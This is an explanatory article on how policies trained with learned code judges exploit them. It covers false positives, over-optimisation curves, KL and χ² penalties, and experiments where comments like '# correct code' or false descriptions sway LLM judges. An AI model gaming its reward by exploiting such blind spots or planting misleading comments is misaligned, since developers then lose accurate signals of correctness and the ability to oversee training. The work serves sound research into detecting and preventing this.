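# Why a learned judge of code correctness can be gamed by the model it trains

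## How a judge of code is trained and where its errors come from

Language models that write programs usually go through a stage of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a program and receives a numerical reward for it. An update to the model's parameters then makes programs with high rewards more likely. Ideally the reward would be true correctness, meaning whether the program does what the task asks on every valid input. Nobody can measure that for most tasks, so developers use a proxy reward, which can come from running tests or from a judge. A judge, or reward model, is a second learned model that reads the task and a candidate program and returns a score for correctness.

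A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong program, and it has a blind spot when it reliably accepts a whole kind of wrong program. A few such errors may be tolerable when the judge only sorts finished programs, but they matter more when its score is used as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including wrong programs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward in ways that do not raise true correctness.

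A small task will serve as the running example: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle element after sorting. For a list of even length, it is the mean of the two middle elements. Here is one candidate:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, which is the correct median. It returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but the median is 2.5. A reviewer who tests the program on three lists, all of odd length, marks it correct.

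### From verdicts to a reward

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divided the work into learning a reward function from people's feedback and then training a policy to optimise it. For code, the whole process runs like this:

1. Developers collect programs, mostly by letting existing models attempt a large set of tasks.
2. Reviewers or test suites label each program correct or incorrect.
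3. Developers fit a judge to the labels.
4. The policy writes several programs for each task.
5. The judge scores them.
6. An update makes the high scorers more likely and the low scorers less likely, and the process returns to step 4.

If the developers leave the judge unchanged while steps 4 to 6 repeat, it is a frozen judge.

Judges usually take one of two forms, the first of which is a yes/no classifier. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built one for software agents that fix bugs in real code repositories. They collected more than 400,000 attempts, kept about 100,000 usable ones, and labelled each by running the tests that a successful fix should make pass. Their judge reads the record of an attempt and answers YES or NO in a single token, and its score is p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)). Suppose such a judge reads the middle-element program and puts probability 0.6 on YES, 0.2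 on NO and the rest on other words. The score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled answer. With the careless reviewer's label, YES, the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and the update raises the score. With the correct label, NO, the loss would be −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and the update would lower the score.

The other form learns from pairs. The judge gives each program an unbounded score r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that program A is better than program B:

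P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises −ln P over pairs in which A is labelled "correct" and B "incorrect". *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge for programming-contest problems this way on 52,574 pairs. Suppose the judge scores the middle-element program 1.0 and a candidate that does not sort 0. The unsorted candidate fails the reviewer's three-list test, so the two form a training pair with the middle-element program as the winner. P is 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between their scores. A fully correct median function would pass the same test and get the same label as the middle-element program. The two would therefore not form a pair, and the judge would not be taught which is better.

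This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so no particular score means "correct", and broken code isn't guaranteed to get the lowest score. Zhu and colleagues therefore give an output zero if they cannot extract valid code from it, and replace every other score r with ln(1 + e^r), which is always positive.

They update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method. The policy writes eight programs for a task, and each program's push is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose, in a smaller group of four, the judge gives 0.75 to the middle-element median, 0.70 to a correct program, and 0.20 and 0.15 to two that never sort. The pushes are +1.09, +0.91, −0.91 and −1.09. With true correctness as the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), the middle-element program would have received −0.58 and the correct one +1.73. The judge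 scored the two better attempts well above the other two, but the largest push still went to a wrong program.

### Why not just run the tests

When good tests exist, they are a more faithful source of reward than a learned judge. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends execution-based reward, which comes from running the program, as the main signal whenever tests can check the result. It also warns that learned evaluators may drift as models change. Developers still use execution-free reward, which comes from a judge that reads the code without running it, because tests are often unavailable or poor. A half-written fragment in a code editor cannot run. Ordinary tests seldom reveal security flaws. Contest problems with carefully checked tests are scarce, and Zhu and colleagues started from a set of 24,000. Shum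 and colleagues note that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the bug in question, so they can fail a correct program.

Speed is another reason to use a learned judge. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with CURE, a method that writes eight tests per problem and runs eight candidate programs against them. On 467 contest problems, CURE took 3.20 seconds per problem to pick a candidate, and the judge took 0.31.

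Tests also give little information about a program beyond pass or fail. If all eight programs in a group fail, all eight rewards are zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Partial credit for the share of tests passed may not fix this. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that when no program in the group passes every test, the updates point in different directions and tend to cancel out. A judge gives every program a graded score, including the ones that fail, so the policy always has a score to improve, but nothing in the process checks that the scores are right.

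### Labels that check only some inputs

The reviewer of the median function made no mistake on the lists she tried, but those lists could not show that the function works on every list. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) says of its own system that an input that breaks a program establishes a failure, but the absence of such an input does not establish correctness. An "incorrect" label can therefore rest on proof, provided the test itself is right, but a "correct" label nearly always means only that no failure had been found when the search stopped.

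Professional test suites also have gaps. One of the test sets that Deng and colleagues use contains 1,046 submissions that passed a programming-contest site's standard tests before members of the site's community found inputs that broke them. Machine-made suites can cover even less. Zhu and colleagues describe a synthetic problem about counting flower arrangements whose statement allows n from 3 to 30, but whose tests stop at n = 9. They wrote a naive recursive solution with exponential running time that passes every test but runs out of time on larger inputs. The suite probably lacks these inputs because its makers kept an input only if most of a group of sampled solutions agreed on the output, and solutions tend to disagree on hard inputs.

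Tests can meet a coverage requirement and still miss errors. KodCode, another synthetic set that Zhu and colleagues examined, requires its tests to reach every branch of the solution. The middle-element median has no branches, so a single list of odd length would satisfy that requirement.

Some developers loosen the labels further. Zhu and colleagues report that in the training data for an earlier judge, AceCodeRM, a program was labelled correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. If a suite tested nine odd-length lists and one even-length list, the middle-element program would pass 90% of the tests and be labelled correct, even though the even-length test exposes its error. Zhu and colleagues tried a cut-off of 70% and got slightly worse results on average than when they required programs to pass every test.

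Human labels have the same gap and some others. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that researchers checked generated code by inspecting its output, reading it line by line and matching it against familiar patterns. Some relied on the model's own explanation of the code, which is circular. The same paper cites an earlier study in which about half of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, and users with moderate programming experience failed to spot the incorrect parts in 39% of answers. The model in that study had not been trained to win those users' approval, and training a model to win reviewers' approval can lead them to miss more errors.

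Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test labels are wrong, but expect the judge to learn a cleaner signal from a large and varied data set than from any single label. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out. It does not help with the median example. If reviewers habitually forget lists of even length, their labels all err in the same way, and training on more of them reinforces the error.

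### Training sets that hold only some kinds of program

Even if every label is right, the judge can still go wrong if the training set is narrow. Suppose all the correct median programs in the set call a sorting function and none of the incorrect ones do. Whether a program sorts the list then predicts its label perfectly. A judge that has learned only this gives a high score to the middle-element program, which sorts the list but is incorrect. Training doesn't correct the error because the set contains no program that sorts the list and still fails.

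Something like this happens with real judges. Zhu and colleagues collected 347 cases in which the program a judge scored highest in a group failed its tests, and compared them with highest-scoring programs that passed. The wrong programs were 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In one problem, about the number of swaps needed to move black balls to the right and white balls to the left, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97. A wrong program of 661 characters, which solves the problem the opposite way round and has a comment on nearly every step, scored 7.53. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge partly treats length and keywords as signs of quality. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because harder problems may have produced both the longer programs and the errors. The wrong programs also came with 38% longer written reasoning, which suggests this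 explanation because the judge does not see the reasoning when it scores the extracted code. The two ball programs are better evidence, since both answer the same question.

A judge can also learn a shortcut from the mix of labels in its training data. Deng and colleagues trained a judge by reinforcement learning on programs of which 85% were faulty, and in one run they rewarded it only for giving the right verdict. The judge could therefore earn the reward on 85% of the programs by calling every program faulty. Its reward rose during training, while its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. It could run code and write its own tests, but over the run its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one.

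Developers can widen the training set to cover a kind of error, but they have to think of that error first. Zhu and colleagues worried that a policy might submit good code for the wrong problem, so they added pairs in which the losing program solves a different task. On a test set that included such mismatches, the judge's AUC (the probability that it scores a random correct program above a random incorrect one) rose from 0.911 to 0.990.

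### Deciding what a program does by reading it

Even with good labels and a varied training set, the judge would have a hard job, because a program's text does not directly show its behaviour. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied counterfeits, which are wrong programs that a language model is likely to write and that pass weak checks. The middle-element median would be a typical example. On sets with equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and were biased towards calling programs correct. GPT-4 reached about 80% without that bias. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to predict a counterfeit's output on a given input, the models often gave the correct program's output instead. For the median, that would mean answering 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 when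 the code returns 3.

Those models are old, and newer ones read code much better. Deng and colleagues gave nine recent models 630 candidate programs for hard contest problems, one third of them correct, with no tools to run code. Accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 90.8%. Rejecting every program would have scored 66.7%, more than the weakest model. On the 1,046 incorrect programs that had passed a contest site's tests, the strongest model accepted about 10% and the most lenient about 31%. These models were only prompted to judge, not specially trained for it, but the figures suggest that a competent reader can still miss many subtle errors.

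A stricter judge accepts fewer incorrect programs but rejects more correct ones. Deng and colleagues added an extra penalty for false positives when training their judge, which can run code. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes the median. A judge that always returns a verdict must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, since a finite number of errors could be fixed with a list of exceptions, which would produce the procedure that the theorem rules out. The limit is weaker in practice, because the theorem covers programs of any length with unlimited memory and does not show that a policy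 would ever write the misjudged ones. A programmer can easily prove a short median function correct, for example.

### Why accuracy on held-out programs gives no guarantee

Before developers use a judge as a reward, they test it on programs they kept out of its training, using measures such as accuracy and AUC. Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.879 on programs from a policy's training run, so the judge misordered about one in eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. Shum and colleagues point out that each misordered pair pulls the policy's update the wrong way.

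Another measure of a judge is calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches the share of programs that are correct. If a judge gives many programs a score of 0.9 and only 60% of them are correct, it is badly calibrated. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts programs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct programs, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In experiments by Shum and colleagues, a judge trained on only 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000.

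They also argue that a perfectly calibrated judge adds no systematic bias to the policy's updates, but this holds only if, among programs with the same score, being wrong is unrelated to the kind of program. Of all the programs that a calibrated judge scores at 0.75, a quarter are wrong. If that quarter consists of middle-element medians and similar programs, the policy can learn to write more of them. Their score stays at 0.75, while the share of programs with that score that are correct falls.

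All of these measures are averages over some collection of programs, but the policy's output moves away from that collection during training. The judge's error rate on the policy's output equals its held-out error rate with each program weighted by how often the policy writes it, divided by how often it appears in the held-out set. These weights have no upper limit, and an estimate made this way leaves out any program missing from the held-out set.

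Suppose one held-out program in 1,000 resembles the middle-element median, and the judge wrongly accepts all of these but gets everything else right, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds that the policy writes such a program, because these programs score a little higher than the rest. Odds of 1 to 999 become 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds, so just over half of the policy's programs are then false positives. The judge has not changed, so it would still score 99.9% on the original held-out set.

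Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that learned models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on, while a reward model has to be accurate in situations the policy has not yet reached. Developers can narrow this gap by training the judge on programs that resemble the policy's later output. Zhu and colleagues took their training programs from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, discarding those from the first 100 of its 250 steps. But that policy was rewarded according to test results, so it had no incentive to write programs that would fool a judge. A policy trained on the judge's own score is rewarded for fooling the judge, and Leike and colleagues cited early experiments in which agents learned to exploit frozen reward models.

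## The measured rise and fall of true quality under optimisation

Researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's output at many stages of training to measure how much the policy gains or loses by exploiting a frozen judge. Human verdicts at every stage would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human reviewers. Their policies answered general written instructions, not coding tasks in particular, but the experiment became the field's standard example of over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

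### A gold model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. The experiment then ran in three steps:

1. A policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.
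2. They train judges of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons.
3. They optimise a policy's output against one frozen judge and track the gold score, which plays no part in the optimisation.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the judge scores highest is kept, which leaves the policy unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

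To put both on one scale, they used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability), and its unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Best-of-n has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves:

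Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the divergence in nats at the peak is a quarter of the divergence at which the score is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

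Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages, and out of 30,000 answers the judge picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

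### What moved the peak

Models trained against larger judges reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same across judge sizes while β was smaller for larger judges, so a larger judge mostly delayed and softened the decline.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence for their suspicion that two judges with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. The gold score may therefore peak later when the judge has a lower held-out loss.

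The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the judge's score and the gold score. They compared only two sizes, and they thought the models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warned that the curves might not describe more capable models.

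Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the divergence. In this experiment, the penalty raised the judge score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. It worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the judge on fresh labels k times during optimisation. If α and β stayed the same each time and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by βd ln k.

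### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too, and the experiment treats those mistakes as truth. If a judge makes the same mistake, which is quite possible when both models build on GPT-3, the measured gap between the two will be too small.

The labels were also unusually clean. The gold model always picks the answer it scores higher, while human reviewers get tired, disagree and sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues name this last problem, the gap between what people label and what they want, as the main limitation of their work. For example, a reviewer who tests a median function only on lists of odd length could approve one that fails on lists of even length. For code, hidden tests could replace the gold model, though they would not cover every case.

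### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in the judge's scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of judge score then adds, on average, a fraction of a point of gold score. The fraction is the gold variance divided by the total variance, or one half if the gold score and noise have equal variance. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the judge's score, but it doesn't fall. It can fall only if errors become more common among the highest judge scores, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on.

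A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a policy maximises the judge's reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/t, the best possible policy gives each program a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(t × reward)

A larger t means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

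Suppose that initially 30% of a policy's programs are correct, and the judge scores them at 0.9. Another 69% are wrong, and the judge scores them at 0.1. The last 1% are also wrong but fall in the judge's blind spot, so it scores them at 1.0. If each score is the probability that the judge accepts the program, the judge is right about 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 of the programs, or about 89%.

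| t | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Blind spot | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | 93% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 34 | 50% | about 0% | 50% | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 7% | about 0% | 93% | 0.99 | 4.1 |

Up to t = 7, optimisation mostly removes the ordinary wrong programs, because their reward is 0.8 below that of the correct ones. Blind-spot programs also become more common, but they are still too rare to matter much. Once the ordinary wrong programs have gone, optimisation can only increase the average reward by replacing correct programs with blind-spot programs, whose reward is 0.1 higher. The ratio of blind-spot to correct programs is (1/30) × e^(0.1t), which reaches 1 at t = 34.

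The peak has an exact location. Differentiating the formula shows that each group's share changes at the rate

share × (the group's reward − mean reward)

Correct programs have a reward of 0.9, so their share grows until the mean reward reaches 0.9, at t = 7.0, and then shrinks. The mean reward never falls, because its rate of change equals the variance of the rewards, which can't be negative. A developer who watches only the judge's score sees it climb from 0.90 to 0.99 and misses the drop in correctness from 93% to 7%.

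The outcome depends on which group has the highest score. If the judge gave the blind spot 0.85 instead of 1.0, correctness would approach 100% as t grew. Making the blind spot rarer only delays the decline in correctness. If it held one program in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the even split would come at t = 80 instead of 34. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly distinguishes a bad output that scores above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, from a bad output with a middling score, which can still slow learning because the policy stays near it for a while.

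True quality also rises and then falls under best-of-n. The judge picks a correct program only when the n candidates include at least one correct program and none from the blind spot, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.69^n. This probability peaks at 88% when n = 10, then falls to 50% at n = 69 and 5% at n = 300. The judge's average accuracy over the pool is a poor guide to the result, because best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies best-of-n by comparing the rank of a candidate's proxy score with its true usefulness within a fixed pool.

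### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the judge was trained on and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed.

They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Whatever the judge, the gain cannot exceed

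σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the formula appears because a policy that stays close to an uninformed starting point can only favour good answers so much. The other term reflects how few answers the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. The sensible allowance for K is therefore around ln(pM), and ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

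To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest judge, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √ln M when they added noise to that judge's labels. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that more data raises the peak score very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √ln M by only 40%.

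The formula describes how true quality levels off, but doesn't explain why it then falls. The proof assumes that the judge's score for each answer is the best estimate the data allows, and optimising such a score doesn't make the policy worse. Real judges can score some wrong answers too high, as in the blind spot. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting and reweighting finished answers, so they have not yet tested the formula on a policy in training.

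### Whether a KL penalty protects the policy

In the three-group example, a developer who knew where the peak was could set the penalty to stop optimisation there. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than stop optimisation at a chosen point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some judges the penalty may not do even that. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

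Their argument concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. If the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, its mean reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Almost all of the policy's answers stay the same, so the mean reward can rise arbitrarily high with no improvement in quality and almost no KL divergence.

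This doesn't work under a bell curve, because extreme scores are so improbable that favouring them adds more divergence than it avoids. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and the judge's error are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The scores of two open reward models for chat looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence from the reference model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot exclude heavier tails, but it found no sign that the catastrophic case occurs in ordinary reward models.

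Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably because the judge's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve and the judge's error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The very highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre answers with large errors in their favour, so selecting for those scores eventually yields no gain in quality. The three-group example also has light tails and dependent errors.

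Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, are more optimistic about keeping a policy close to its starting point. They assume only that the proxy reward and the true reward correlate on the starting policy's behaviour, and prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. But in the three-group example, correctness collapses if the penalty is too weak, even though the correlation is 0.97 at the start.

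The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the proof by Laidlaw and colleagues supports a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence. This divergence is the sum of (new probability)² / (starting probability) over all outputs, minus 1, so it grows very quickly when a rare output becomes common. The trick that has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million. In the three-group example, the best χ² penalty would give 96% correct programs, and the best KL penalty 93%. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in four settings, including language models trained on human preferences. They found that results depended less on the strength of the penalty with χ² than with KL, and that χ² often gave better true reward. They also recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach, as well as the actions they take in each.

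Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a related remedy for heavy-tailed rewards, replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes ln(1 + χ²). They prove that this keeps the reward from growing without limit. In their experiments it preserved the match between proxy and gold reward better than KL did, but they had deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked them.

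The catastrophic case cannot arise with the judge in *SWE-RM*, because its scores lie between 0 and 1 and no program can have an extreme reward. The judge in *CodeScaler* has no upper limit on its reward, so the catastrophic case remains possible, but Kwa and colleagues did not measure the tails of any code judge. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen when the score is limited, as in the three-group example, where every reward lies between 0.1 and 1.

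### When wrong programs score no higher than correct ones

In the three-group example, correctness collapses because the blind spot scores higher than the correct programs. A test suite or a yes/no judge gives both groups the same reward, so under the formula their ratio would never change from 1 to 30. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that wrong programs can still take over in this case, because an update that makes one program more likely in a real policy also changes the probability of many others.

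They study a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and a policy that always moves in the direction that raises acceptance fastest, in infinitely small steps. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in the policy's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

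(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_wrong − s_correct|² > 0

where "wrong" means wrong but accepted. Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose that correct median functions tend to be shorter than the rejected ones. The middle-element version is shorter still, so a policy that learns to write shorter code may drift past the correct program to the wrong one. They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because wrong answers that are already common contribute more to each update.

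If the policy had a separate parameter for each of the three groups, leakage would be −1 and hack bias 2q, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, would grow only once it exceeded half. With shared parameters, the threshold can be lower. In one simulation, correctness improved throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

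Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that got those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and taught the model to copy it in advance, so the result shows how far acceptance and correctness can diverge once a model has learned to exploit the checker, not how often models learn to do so on their own.

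They also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, answers and verdicts, and would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no penalty computed only from the policy and the checker's verdicts, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for true correctness and add a correction that pushes the policy away from the errors found, without slowing the rise in acceptance. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits in that experiment were always right and all the errors were of one planted kind, so a partial sample was unusually informative.

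## Code judges swayed by comments, names and unused functions

Moya and colleagues planted the weakness in their checker. Real code judges have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a simple test reveals some of them. The tester edits a program's text in a way that cannot change its behaviour, then asks the judge for a second verdict. If the verdict changes, one of the two is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. Here is the middle-element median after two such edits:

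```python
# correct code
def median(qhTzLw):
    vKxoRb = sorted(qhTzLw)
    return vKxoRb[len(vKxoRb) // 2]
```

Python ignores the comment, and the new names stand for the same values as the old ones, so the function makes the same errors as before. Renaming can sometimes change how a program behaves, however. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) leaves out cases where a name affects how the program runs or communicates with other code. For example, a call written as `median(xs=[3, 1, 2])` would fail after the edit above.

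By about 2020, researchers were using such edits to fool neural models that named functions or looked for security flaws. They took the idea from work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to pixels can change the predicted label. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) used renaming and useless statements to check whether judges had reached their correct verdicts by luck.

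### Six edits and six judges

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran the test on LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to give a verdict. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. Each problem came with one correct and one wrong submission by human contestants, which makes 2,000 programs in all. The wrong programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Moon and colleagues removed all existing comments and then made one of six edits:

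- a first line reading "correct code"
- a first line saying that an expert wrote the code and guarantees it
- a first line saying that a beginner wrote the code and it may contain errors
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random 24-letter names for the variables
- an unused function at the top, taken from a correct solution to another problem

The judge was prompted to reason through the program's logic and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the results for Python. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong programs it rejected.

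| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaMA 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 | 49.0 / 83.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 | 83.3 / 58.1 |
| Expert author | 84.6 / 60.8 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 63.2 / 81.3 | 46.2 / 83.5 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 / 71.0 | 76.0 / 67.8 | 53.2 / 86.8 | 49.5 / 84.9 |
| False description | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 | 24.5 / 93.0 |
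| Random names | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 | 50.0 / 81.9 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 67.2 | 81.6 / 56.8 | 60.7 / 80.2 | 44.4 / 82.8 |

The "correct code" comment made all six judges accept more programs, both correct and wrong, in all five languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 84.8% of wrong Java programs without the comment and 65.5% with it, so the comment more than doubled its false positives. Even the two smallest judges, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA 3.1 8B, which rejected most programs of either kind, accepted more with the comment.

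False descriptions had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Across all judges and languages, they moved accuracy up or down by an average of 15.3 percentage points. The average was 5.6 points for the beginner comment, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for one unused function. The expert comment had no consistent effect on some judges. Each figure comes from only 200 programs, so changes of one or two points could be chance.

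An edit can change many of a judge's verdicts with little net change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that write checks for hardware designs. Renaming raised one model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, but the model went wrong on 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right.

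Among the programs Moon and colleagues examined closely was a five-line Python program that calculates how long a group needs to travel through six cities, given the capacity of each vehicle. The judge accepted the plain version, which is correct, but rejected it when a false description, a beginner comment or an unused function was added. When it rejected the version with the false description, the judge had copied that description into its reasoning.

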